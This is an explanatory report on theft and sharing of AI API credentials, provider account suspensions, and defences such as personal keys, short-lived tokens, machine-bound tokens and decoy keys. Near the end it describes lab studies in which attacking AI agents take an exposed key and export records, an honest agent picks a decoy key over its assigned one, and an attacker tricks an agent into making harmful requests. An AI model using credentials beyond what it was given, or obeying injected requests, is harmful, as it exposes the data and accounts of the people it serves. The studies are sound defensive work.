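A lawful reseller has the provider's permission to resell access and pays for what its customers use. The provider can therefore list approved resellers' keys and exempt them from any automatic rule against pooled traffic. For other services, the provider can buy access, send a recognizable string through it, and see which key the string arrives under. If the key belongs to a retailer with no connection to AI resale, theft is a likely explanation. If it is the reseller's own key, the provider can check whether their agreement allows resale.

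Price is a weaker guide to whether a relay uses stolen keys. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* (2026) reports illicit sellers offering discounts of 70% to 90% on standard subscriptions, but a relay can also cut its costs by supplying a cheaper model than the one it advertises. Wu and colleagues found that seven of the ten relays charging less than the official price gave answers that differed from the official service's for at least one model, compared with two of the ten charging the same or more. With so few relays, a gap this large could arise by chance about 7% of the time. The sample also left out services that accept only cryptocurrency, which may include many of the illicit ones. A very low price therefore justifies a test purchase, but it is weak evidence for disabling a key.

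Buyers may not know which kind of service they are using. Unit 42 says many customers of illicit relays are developers looking for cheaper access. They lose what they paid for when the relay's keys stop working, and they may also have sent the relay confidential code.

An unlawful relay might be a customer of a lawful service. The investigator's string would then arrive under the lawful service's key, and revoking that key would cut off the service's other customers. The provider can instead give the service the string and the time of the request. The service can then check its own records to find which customer sent the string and close that one account, as a television operator switches off a single card.

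## Shared accounts and mistaken suspensions

Relays running on stolen keys put many people behind one credential, but so do lawful resellers and much more ordinary arrangements. A provider that treats heavy sharing as a sign of theft will cut off some customers who have done nothing wrong.

### How many people come to share a credential

When a team shares a key, requests come from whatever offices, homes and cloud servers its members use, and scheduled jobs continue overnight.

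An app can put far more people behind a key. Unless the developer passes on an identifier for each user, the requests from a homework app's 50,000 pupils all appear to the provider to come from one customer with a very wide range of interests.

A university or company network often sends all its members' traffic through a few internet addresses, so hundreds of separate accounts seem to be in one place. Someone running hundreds of fraudulent accounts from one office would look the same.

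Carahsoft, an authorized reseller, supplies Anthropic's services to US government buyers on terms that let them build the models into products for their own customers and end users. When a buyer does this, both the reseller and the buyer are between Anthropic and the person using the product.

| Signal | Lawful cause | Cause after a theft | Evidence that could separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| One key used from many places | Staff working from home, or an app with servers in several regions | A thief or relay using its own servers | The customer's list of its own addresses |
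| Requests at all hours | Scheduled jobs, or users in other time zones | A relay with customers around the world | Whether requests continue when the customer pauses its programs |
| Unrelated subjects and languages | A general-purpose chatbot | A relay's many customers | Whether each request contains the app's usual instructions |
| Many accounts at one address | A university or company network | One operator using many stolen accounts | The accounts' creation dates and payment details |

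The provider can, on its own, check for the app's instructions. An app usually sends the same developer-written text with every request, and a stranger who has only the key will not know to include it. But a thief who broke into the developer's server could have copied the instructions along with the key, and a team whose members each write their own programs has no standard text to look for.

### What the terms allow

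Whether sharing is lawful depends on the provider's permission as well as the owner's. Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), a subscriber may not share a login or make the account available to anyone else. A couple sharing one subscription therefore break the contract even if the owner has agreed. API keys have separate commercial terms, under which companies build products for other people.

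Hou and colleagues examined the terms of 62 AI services and found that 48 restricted account sharing and 50 restricted redistribution, including services that allow these under certain conditions. The study also covers services with free access through a website or app, so these counts are not evidence that most providers object to a team sharing an API key.

Providers disagree about whether subscribers may use their own accounts through another company's software, so the same program could be against the rules at one provider and allowed at another. In the forum thread *Account Restricted Without WARNING*, a Google employee quoted the terms of Antigravity, the company's AI programming product. The terms prohibit using third-party tools to access the service and name OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, as an example. *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown*, a programmer's blog post, traces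 a similar rule at Anthropic, which later softened it with a monthly credit for such tools. OpenAI instead arranged for its subscribers to use OpenCode and similar programs.

The customer bears most of the immediate loss from a mistaken suspension, though Anthropic may also lose revenue and goodwill. Anthropic's consumer terms allow it to suspend access without notice. According to ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, a third-party summary, the commercial terms allow suspension if Anthropic reasonably believes the customer has broken the rules, and Anthropic does not have to compensate the customer for lost business. The terms for schools also make the customer responsible for all activity under its account and require it to report a compromise promptly.

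### Stolen Claude sessions

On 4 August 2026 Grant De Swardt, an AI consultant in England, noticed that usage on his $200-a-month Claude subscription was climbing while he was not working. He disabled everything connected to the account, but in one interval his usage still rose from 45% to 55% of the allowance, according to OODA Loop's *Hackers are stealing Claude tokens from subscribers*.

According to eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Are Hijacking Claude Accounts and Burning Through Paid Usage* (2026), Anthropic told De Swardt that someone had used a stolen session to create login tokens for Claude Code, its programming tool. Anthropic suspended the paid account, cancelled all its sessions and tokens, and refunded £44.49 for the rest of the subscription. Cancelling only the stolen session might have left the thief's new tokens working.

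Anthropic attributed the thefts to infostealers, malware that copies passwords and login data from a victim's computer. Help Net Security's *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions* explains that two-factor authentication did not help because it protects only the login step. After login, the website gives the browser a cookie that keeps the user signed in, and a thief who copies the cookie appears to be already logged in. De Swardt denies that his computer was compromised.

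Other victims lost less. Anthropic signed them out, refunded unauthorised charges and removed their saved payment cards, which prevented further charges on accounts that bought extra usage automatically. In an email quoted in Malwarebytes' *Infostealers are hijacking Claude accounts at users’ expense* (2026), Anthropic told them to log back in and add the card again. It also told victims to remove the malware first, since signing out would stop the stolen sessions but leave the infection in place.

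The same malware threatens other providers' customers. Okta searched a set of stolen data and found 2,937 encrypted login tokens, most of them issued by OpenAI. When the data became public on 2 August, 1,843 of its tokens, counting both encrypted and unencrypted ones, had not expired.

In these cases the provider had to separate two people using one personal account. The terms allowed only one person to use it, an advantage the provider lacks with a team's API key. Signing everybody out and asking the owner to sign back in was reasonable because no colleagues or customers depended on the session.

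### Google's bans on OpenClaw users

In February 2026 Google cut off subscribers who had connected OpenClaw to Antigravity using their own paid accounts, some of which cost $250 a month. VentureBeat quotes Varun Mohan, who runs Antigravity, blaming a "massive increase in malicious usage" that had degraded the service for everyone else. Mohan acknowledged that some of these subscribers had not known they were breaking the terms, and promised them a way to regain access.

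Google blocked accounts where most of the activity, in many cases over 90%, came from outside Antigravity, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). That is strong evidence of which program sent the requests, but not of malice. On Google's forum, one subscriber wrote that OpenClaw had used their Antigravity login by default without their knowledge. Another blamed their ban on an extension that only tracked how much of their allowance was left.

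Users also disagreed about how much access they had lost. Some wrote that they could no longer access their Google accounts, but Google DeepMind told VentureBeat that it had blocked only Antigravity. Google later announced an automatic unban for all affected accounts, by which time one user had waited two weeks.

Anthropic had enforced its own rule more narrowly on 9 January. Its servers began refusing requests that other companies' tools made with a Claude subscriber's login, and returned an error message that the login was only for Claude Code. Subscribers could still use Claude Code. Anthropic gave no warning either, so people's software broke overnight, but they did not have to appeal to get their accounts back.

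### Whole companies suspended

On Friday 17 April 2026, Anthropic suspended more than 60 accounts belonging to Belo, an Argentine financial technology company. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic's email mentioned a usage policy violation without giving details, and offered an online form as the only way to appeal. Staff lost their conversation histories and the connections between Claude and their other software.

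Belo's chief executive, Patricio Molina, complained publicly, and Anthropic restored access after about 15 hours. According to Index.vn, Anthropic apologised briefly and said the detection had been a false positive. It did not explain what had triggered it, so outsiders cannot tell whether account sharing was involved.

An employee of an agricultural technology company, posting as alpinisme, described a similar suspension in the forum post *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*. The employee wrote that about 70 colleagues found their accounts suspended on a Monday morning. Each had received an individual email, so the employee first assumed the ban was personal. A day and a half later, the company had received no explanation. The post is anonymous and one-sided, and the company may have broken a rule without the employee knowing.

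The company's API keys kept working, so any products that used them were unaffected. But its administrators could no longer see usage or billing because Anthropic had banned their email addresses. If one of those keys had leaked, the administrators would presumably have been unable to detect the theft or disable the key. To contain a leak, a provider needs instead to disable the key and leave the administrators in control of the account.

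Public attention may have helped both Belo and Peter Steinberger, the creator of OpenClaw, whose Claude account Anthropic suspended on 10 April for "suspicious activity". *Anthropic Temporarily Bans OpenClaw Creator From Accessing Claude* (Speak, 2026) reports that Steinberger regained access within hours, after a post about the suspension spread. Both accounts might have come back as quickly without publicity, but the agricultural company was still waiting when its employee wrote their post.

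### Bans, appeals and reversals

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, *System Trust and Reporting*, 2026), about eight times as many as in the previous six months. The earliest figures below are from Anthropic (2025).

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
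| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | About 1,000 | About 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Anthropic's false-positive rate is the share of honest accounts that it bans by mistake. The last column does not show this rate. Calculating it requires the number of honest accounts, which is not in these figures, and the number of honest people banned, including those who never appealed.

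Suppose reviewers in early 2026 overturned every mistaken ban that was appealed, and no others. If half of the wrongly banned users appealed, there were 84,000 mistaken bans, or 0.7% of all bans. If only one in 20 appealed, there were 840,000, or 7.4%. Either way, 10.6% of appeals succeeded. With 100 million honest accounts, a figure chosen only for illustration, the false-positive rate would be 0.08% in the first case and 0.8% in the second.

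Reviewers may also reject an honest appeal or forgive somebody who broke a rule. Some appeals concern bans from an earlier period. The success rate of appeals roughly tripled between late 2025 and early 2026, which could mean that Anthropic was making more mistakes, that reviewers had become more lenient, or that more of the people appealing were honest.

The ban count covers every kind of violation, so readers cannot tell from it how often Anthropic mistakes a shared account for a stolen one. Most of the banned accounts could belong to fraudsters who create them in bulk. If 11 million of the bans in early 2026 were on such accounts, the 42,000 reversals would equal about a tenth of the remaining 400,000. Counting accounts also understates the effect of some mistakes, because a ban on a developer's single account could cut off thousands of people who use the developer's app.

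### Responding in steps

A provider that suspects a credential can start by slowing it down, rather than ignoring it or suspending the whole customer. This limits a thief's spending while the provider investigates.

Slowing a key does not protect its owner's service, however. Suppose a company normally sends 1,000 requests an hour and a thief adds 9,000. If the provider caps the key at 2,000 and refuses requests at random, one request in five gets through, so the company completes only 200 of its requests and the thief completes 1,800. A cap works better if the provider can apply it only to requests from unfamiliar addresses.

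Meanwhile, the provider can ask the customer whether the use is expected. It should ask an administrator through contact details already on file, because a thief with a stolen session could answer a question shown inside the account. Even email may be unsafe after an infostealer attack, since the malware copies saved passwords, so a second contact at the company would help.

An identity check is a poor test for suspected key theft when a team shares a key, because a passport shows who is answering but not whether the company has allowed that person to use the key. The check can also bring up matters unrelated to the suspected theft. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) says that in October 2026 several users reported losing their accounts after verifying their identity with Russian documents. One of them was a paying subscriber in New Zealand. Tech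 Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reports that Anthropic uses these checks for security and compliance and had not confirmed that nationality was the reason for the bans.

Under a policy that took effect on 12 November, eligibility for Claude depends on where users are and who owns their company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) notes that access from an unsupported region can trigger an identity check. Honest customers may hesitate to verify themselves if they fear that they could lose their account as a result.

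If the administrator confirms a theft, or the provider finds the key exposed publicly, the provider should disable that key and keep the organization's other keys active. Suspending the organization makes sense when the organization itself seems responsible, or when a thief controls an administrator's account and can keep creating keys. Even then, the provider could stop requests to the models but let a verified administrator see the logs, revoke keys and export data.

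Anthropic has something close to this intermediate step. It can put an organization "on hold" because of unusual activity while a member's own account stays in good standing, and the member can click a button to request a review. Its warnings to API customers are less precise because they depend on violations across the entire API account, so a few users of a large app could cause its developer to receive a warning.

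### Suspending first or giving notice

The case for suspending at once is strongest when a thief might do something worse than run up a bill. Anthropic (2026) warns in a report on misuse of its models that AI lets attackers work faster, against more targets and with fewer resources. Giving the owner an hour's notice before suspension also gives an attacker another hour of access. If the owner is the attacker, the notice gives them time to finish the attack.

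How much suspicion justifies immediate suspension depends on the harm at stake. Let p be the chance that a key is stolen, H the harm a thief would do in an hour, and L what honest users would lose from an hour's suspension. If notice would let an honest customer avoid the interruption, the provider should suspend at once when

pH > L

or, equivalently, when p is greater than L/H. For a company with 60 users who each lose $20 of work an hour, L is $1,200.

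| What a thief might do (illustrative figures) | Expected harm per hour | Chance of theft that justifies immediate suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Spend at the rate of METR's thief | About $1,200 | About 100% |
| Spend $100,000 a day | About $4,200 | 29% |
| One thief in 10,000 does $50 million of damage in that hour | $5,000 | 24% |
| One thief in 1,000 does $50 million of damage in that hour | $50,000 | 2.4% |

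Because thefts are rare, an alarm for unusual use may be right less than 10% of the time. That accuracy would justify suspending the company only in the last row. The last two rows differ only in how many thieves would attempt something catastrophic, and nobody has a reliable estimate of that number. A provider could justify suspending almost anyone by assuming the worst, but it would wait too long in the rare serious case if it considered only the bill.

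The provider can avoid much of this dilemma by refusing dangerous requests instead of suspending the account. Neither a customer nor a thief has the right to use a model to attack a hospital, so the provider does not need to know which of them sent the request. The customer's other work keeps running, which makes L very small.

This fails if an attacker splits the work into requests that each look harmless, or if the key gives access to a model without its usual safeguards. A provider has good reason to disable a key to a model without those safeguards on much weaker suspicion. Few customers have such keys, so the provider could agree on an emergency contact with each of them in advance.

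When a provider suspends an account before reviewing it, the harm from a mistake depends on how long the review takes. Shortening Belo's 15-hour suspension to one hour would have reduced the lost time by the same proportion as preventing 14 out of 15 such suspensions.

Fast reviews would require a large but feasible staff. Anthropic received about 2,200 appeals a day in the first half of 2026. If each took ten minutes to review, 46 people working eight-hour shifts could keep up. They could start with the suspensions that affect the most people, so that a company with 60 employees locked out would not wait behind thousands of appeals from individual users.

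## Separate, short-lived and machine-bound credentials

Cutting off a credential, rightly or wrongly, does less harm when fewer people depend on it. AI providers now offer several rough equivalents of television's personal decryption keys. Most are optional, so customers have to set them up before a key leaks.

### One key for each person or program

OpenAI tells customers to use a separate key for each team member, and its terms of use forbid sharing keys. For programs, Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026) recommends service accounts, which give each program its own identity and record of use. A company can set this up as follows:

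1. An administrator invites each employee to the organization, and each gets a personal key.
2. The administrator creates a service account for each program, so that no program depends on an employee's key.
3. The administrator gives each key an expiry date and only the permissions it needs.
4. If a key leaks, the administrator disables it, and the person or program that used it gets a new one.

Suppose a company's 200 employees each use an AI model from their own computer. If they share one key, revoking it after a leak from any computer takes all 200 offline, whereas with separate keys, revoking the leaked one takes only one person offline.

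Separate keys do not make leaks rarer. If each computer has a 1% chance of leaking its key in a year, the company should expect two leaks a year under either arrangement, with an 87% chance of at least one. The table assumes that each leak interrupts work for three hours, and that a key takes three minutes to create and five to install on a computer.

| Illustrative figures | One shared key | 200 personal keys |
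|---|---|---|
| People offline after one leak | 200 | 1 |
| Working hours interrupted by two leaks | 1,200 | 6 |
| Staff time to replace every key four times a year | 67 hours | 107 hours |
| Extra staff time to replace keys after 20 employees leave | 334 hours | None |

Routine replacements take 40 hours more with personal keys because somebody has to create 200 of them each time. But anyone who leaves the company may take a copy of a shared key, so the company should replace it on every remaining computer. With personal keys, an administrator only has to make sure the departing employee's key no longer works.

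An administrator's program can list and disable Anthropic keys but not create them, according to docs.rs' *api_keys.rs*, the notes to a third-party program for managing Anthropic accounts. HashiCorp sells a system that creates OpenAI keys on request and lets them expire after seconds or hours. That system must hold a credential that can create keys, so a break-in there would be worse than losing any one key.

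Separate keys also make theft easier to notice. If 200 employees each normally spend $50 a day, a thief who spends $1,000 in a day raises spending on a shared key by 10%, but on a personal key to 21 times its usual level. The company can limit the loss further by giving each employee a project or workspace with its own spending limit, although Anthropic's default maximum of 100 workspaces is too few for 200 people.

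These benefits disappear if the company stores all 200 keys with an intermediary such as OpenCode and an intruder takes them together.

### An identifier for each user of an app

An app's developer cannot safely put a provider's key on each customer's phone, as the leaking iPhone apps showed. The developer can instead keep one key on a server and label each request with the customer it came from. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes how this works:

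1. The developer gives each end user a stable identifier that does not reveal their name.
2. The developer's server sends the identifier with every request it makes for that user.
3. OpenAI assesses the risk of each request. If it suspects a violation, it may delay the answer while it runs more checks.
4. If OpenAI is highly confident that a user has broken its rules, it blocks that identifier. The user's later requests fail, while the app's other users keep their access.

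OpenAI can therefore block one end user without blocking the whole app, but it currently applies these blocks to suspicious biology or chemistry requests, not to unexplained spending. It also cannot unblock an identifier. A developer could restore a wrongly blocked user by assigning a new identifier, but a dishonest developer could do the same for a correctly blocked user.

The app itself can still lose access to the model. If an organization repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI emails a warning. If the requests continue, it cuts off the whole organization's access to the model, usually after seven days.

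Other providers offer less precise controls, or describe them less precisely. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* says that Vercel's gateway, which routes requests to many providers, passes these identifiers to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* describes them as optional and mentions "more targeted action" against misuse, but doesn't promise to block only the user responsible. A developer requesting the feature on Google's developer forum complained that the Gemini service for live conversations had no such identifier, so one abusive user could endanger the whole app's access.

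Developers may also misunderstand what a control does. OpenRouter's *User Tracking* lets a developer register end users and mark them inactive, but marking a user inactive does not block their requests.

All these systems rely on the app to report its users accurately. A dishonest app could spread one heavy user's requests over 1,000 identifiers, so that each appears to belong to a light user. An honest developer might accidentally send the same identifier for every user, and blocking it would then take them all offline.

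Blocking an identifier also doesn't stop someone who has stolen the app's key, because the thief can invent a new identifier for each request. The provider still has to revoke the key.

Anthropic is testing a more formal arrangement, described in its *User Profiles*. A platform registers its end customers and can name the customer each request serves. A profile also records whether the customer is an individual user of the platform's product or a company that buys Claude access through it, which could help Anthropic recognise lawful resellers. Anthropic does not verify the details that platforms supply, according to its *List User Profiles*.

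Platforms can, however, send customers a link to Anthropic's verification portal. This could give Anthropic better evidence of who a customer is, but a dishonest platform could still send other people's requests under a verified customer's profile.

### The cost to privacy

A stable identifier lets a provider link one person's requests over months, even if it never learns their name. Somebody might ask a health app about a medical test in March and mention their employer in June. Each request may reveal little, but together they could identify the person. The app could assign a new identifier for every session, but then a blocked user could return by starting a new session.

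OpenAI and Anthropic both advise developers to hash names or email addresses, which turns them into strings that nobody can directly convert back. An ordinary hash function offers limited protection, because anyone with a list of ten million email addresses can hash them all on a normal computer in seconds and look for matches. A random identifier is safer, provided that only the app can look up whom it belongs to.

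Some providers ask for more identifying information. An Anthropic user profile can include the customer's real name, country and account status. Anthropic also requires a passport or driving licence for certain uses of Claude. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reports that some users feared the company would keep their data and use it for other purposes, which Anthropic denied.

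Personal keys have a similar cost inside a company, since an employer can see how much each person uses the model and when.

These burdens are easier to justify when a user might get help with a biological weapon than when the main danger is a large bill, which a spending cap can limit without identifying anyone.

### Tokens that expire within hours

A program running on a cloud platform can often prove its identity without a permanent API key. Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* describes how it can exchange that proof for a temporary token:

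1. An administrator tells Anthropic which identity provider to trust, such as Amazon's or Google's cloud, and which programs may act as which service account.
2. The cloud platform gives the program a signed statement of its identity.
3. The program sends the statement to Anthropic, which checks the signature and the administrator's rules.
4. Anthropic returns a token that lasts for one hour by default. The administrator can choose any lifetime from 60 seconds to 24 hours.
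5. The program uses the token for its requests and repeats the exchange before it expires.

OpenAI's *Workload identity federation* describes much the same process. OpenAI's *Workload identity token exchange* sets a maximum lifetime of one hour.

Someone who copies a one-hour token at a random moment can use it for about 30 minutes on average. METR's thief spent roughly $1,200 an hour, so a copied token would have let the thief spend about $600, a thousandth of the actual total. But METR's server was open to the internet for several days, and an intruder who could run programs on it might have requested a new token every hour until METR closed it.

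Revoking a temporary token can take longer than revoking an ordinary key. According to Anthropic's *Archive Federation Rule*, archiving a rule immediately stops programs from getting new tokens under it, but existing tokens work until they expire. An owner who chose a 24-hour lifetime might therefore wait almost a day, whereas OpenAI can revoke an API key within seconds. A short lifetime avoids most of this delay.

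Short lifetimes also make honest programs depend more on the identity provider. Anthropic's software tries to renew a token two minutes before it expires. If renewal is still failing 30 seconds before expiry, the program gets an error. With one-hour tokens, an outage at the identity provider could stop all the company's programs within an hour, even if Anthropic's models are working normally.

A company that switches to temporary tokens can remain at risk if a permanent API key is still stored on the computer, because Anthropic's software uses that key instead of requesting a token. The program appears to work, but a thief with a copy of the key can keep using it too. The company has to remove the key everywhere and then revoke it.

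Temporary tokens also don't guarantee that each program has a separate identity. An administrator could write one rule that accepts every program in the company, and archiving that rule would stop all of them from renewing their tokens. OpenAI recommends a dedicated account for each program. It allows 50 links to service accounts under each identity provider, so a company with 200 programs would need to register at least four providers to follow this advice.

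### Tokens tied to one machine

A temporary token is still a bearer credential, so a copy works until it expires. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, define an internet standard that makes a copied token useless by itself. Like binding a smart card to one receiver, it ties access to a particular device:

1. The program creates a private key, which stays on its machine, and a matching public key, which it can share.
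2. When it asks for a token, it signs a short message with the private key. The server issues a token tied to the public key.
3. For every later request, the program signs a new proof. This contains the web address it is contacting, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token.
4. The server checks that the signature matches the public key, that the proof is recent, and that it belongs to this token and address.

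A thief who has copied only the token cannot sign a proof. If the thief also intercepts a proof, it should work for no more than a few seconds or minutes, and the server can reject it sooner by storing the unique numbers of the proofs it has already received.

Keeping the private key in a security chip prevents an intruder who controls the machine from copying it, but the intruder can still make the chip sign proofs and then use them from another computer. Fett and colleagues also warn that an intruder, or even the machine's legitimate user, could sign proofs dated in the future for later use elsewhere. The server can prevent this by requiring each proof to include a recent, unpredictable value from the server.

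Even so, machine-bound tokens would make relays harder to run. A relay can store thousands of copied API keys, but to use machine-bound tokens it would need continuing access to each victim's computer. It would lose that access when the victim removed the malware or turned the computer off.

AI agents can misuse access without ever seeing a credential. In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested their own company's system for hiding keys from an agent. The agent names the service it wants, and separate software adds the key to the request. In this small test, the key stayed hidden in all 16 checks. But if an attacker tricks the agent into making a harmful request that the key permits, the software will still add the key.

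OpenAI's temporary tokens do not use DPoP, and Anthropic's documentation says to send its temporary tokens as ordinary bearer tokens. OpenAI's *Mutual TLS* describes the closest available equivalent, which lets a customer require a certificate with every request as well as a key or token. Using the certificate requires a private key stored on the customer's machine, so a thief who has copied only the API key gets an error.

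This protects against outsiders better than against insiders. OpenAI checks both the certificate and the token but doesn't tie one to the other. Someone who controls one of a company's machines could therefore use that machine's certificate with a token copied from another machine.

Excluding a single machine also takes some care, because OpenAI does not check lists of revoked certificates. If the certificates for all 200 of a company's machines were issued under one master certificate, deactivating it cuts off every machine. The company cannot give each machine its own master certificate, because OpenAI accepts only 50 per organization. The company could instead add a filter that rejects the stolen certificate by name, or disable the API key that the machine used.

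### Decoy keys

A decoy key is a credential that no honest program has any reason to use, so anyone who uses one has probably been looking for keys to steal. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) tested whether AI agents would use such keys and whether a server could then block only the agent responsible.

Ghifiardi built a laboratory service with made-up records and credentials. One of its debugging pages exposed a working key to the records. In an early trial, Ghifiardi placed decoys elsewhere on the service. The attacking agent ignored them, took the working key and exported the records in six requests.

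Ghifiardi then put the decoy where the real key had been. Anyone who used it lost access for 15 minutes, even if they also had a valid key. The main experiment compared three versions of the service, with 20 attacks on each:

| Version of the service | Attacks that exported the records | Attackers blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The page exposes a real key | 20 of 20 | 0 |
| The page is removed | 0 of 20 | 0 |
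| The page offers a decoy key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Removing the real key prevented the thefts. The decoy added no measurable further protection, but it did provide a way to identify and block the attacker. In the one attack that did not end in a block, the agent tried a key the service did not recognise and never used the decoy.

In a separate test on Google's cloud, an attacker logged in to a decoy server. Within about 0.3 seconds, the service was refusing the attacker's requests, even though the attacker had a valid token. A legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests.

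The results come from one simple service and two small AI models, and Ghifiardi told the agents in the main experiment where to look. Twenty failed attacks are also too few to rule out a true success rate of up to 16%. The service identified clients mainly by network address, so in an office with a shared address, one person's use of the decoy could block all their colleagues.

Honest AI agents may also use decoy keys, which weakens the assumption that only thieves do. In another trial, Ghifiardi gave a legitimate agent the correct key, but it found the decoy, chose it instead and lost access.

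The reliability of these alarms depends heavily on how often honest agents trigger decoys. Suppose again that thieves are using 1,000 of a provider's 1,000,000 keys, that every customer has a decoy, and that 95% of the thieves try it. If one honest customer in 10,000 also triggers a decoy, about 90% of the alarms will identify thieves. If one in 100 does, only 8.7% will, which is no better than the detector for unusual use. Ghifiardi's 15-minute block suits this uncertainty because an honest client gets its access back without an appeal.

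A company could use the tools it already has to make a simple decoy by creating a real API key in an empty project with a very low spending limit, storing it beside the keys its programs use, and setting an alert for any request made with it. Thieves sometimes test a stolen key days before using it heavily, as in the theft that Read and McCarthy followed. If they test the decoy too, the company has time to replace the keys its programs use before most of the damage is done.
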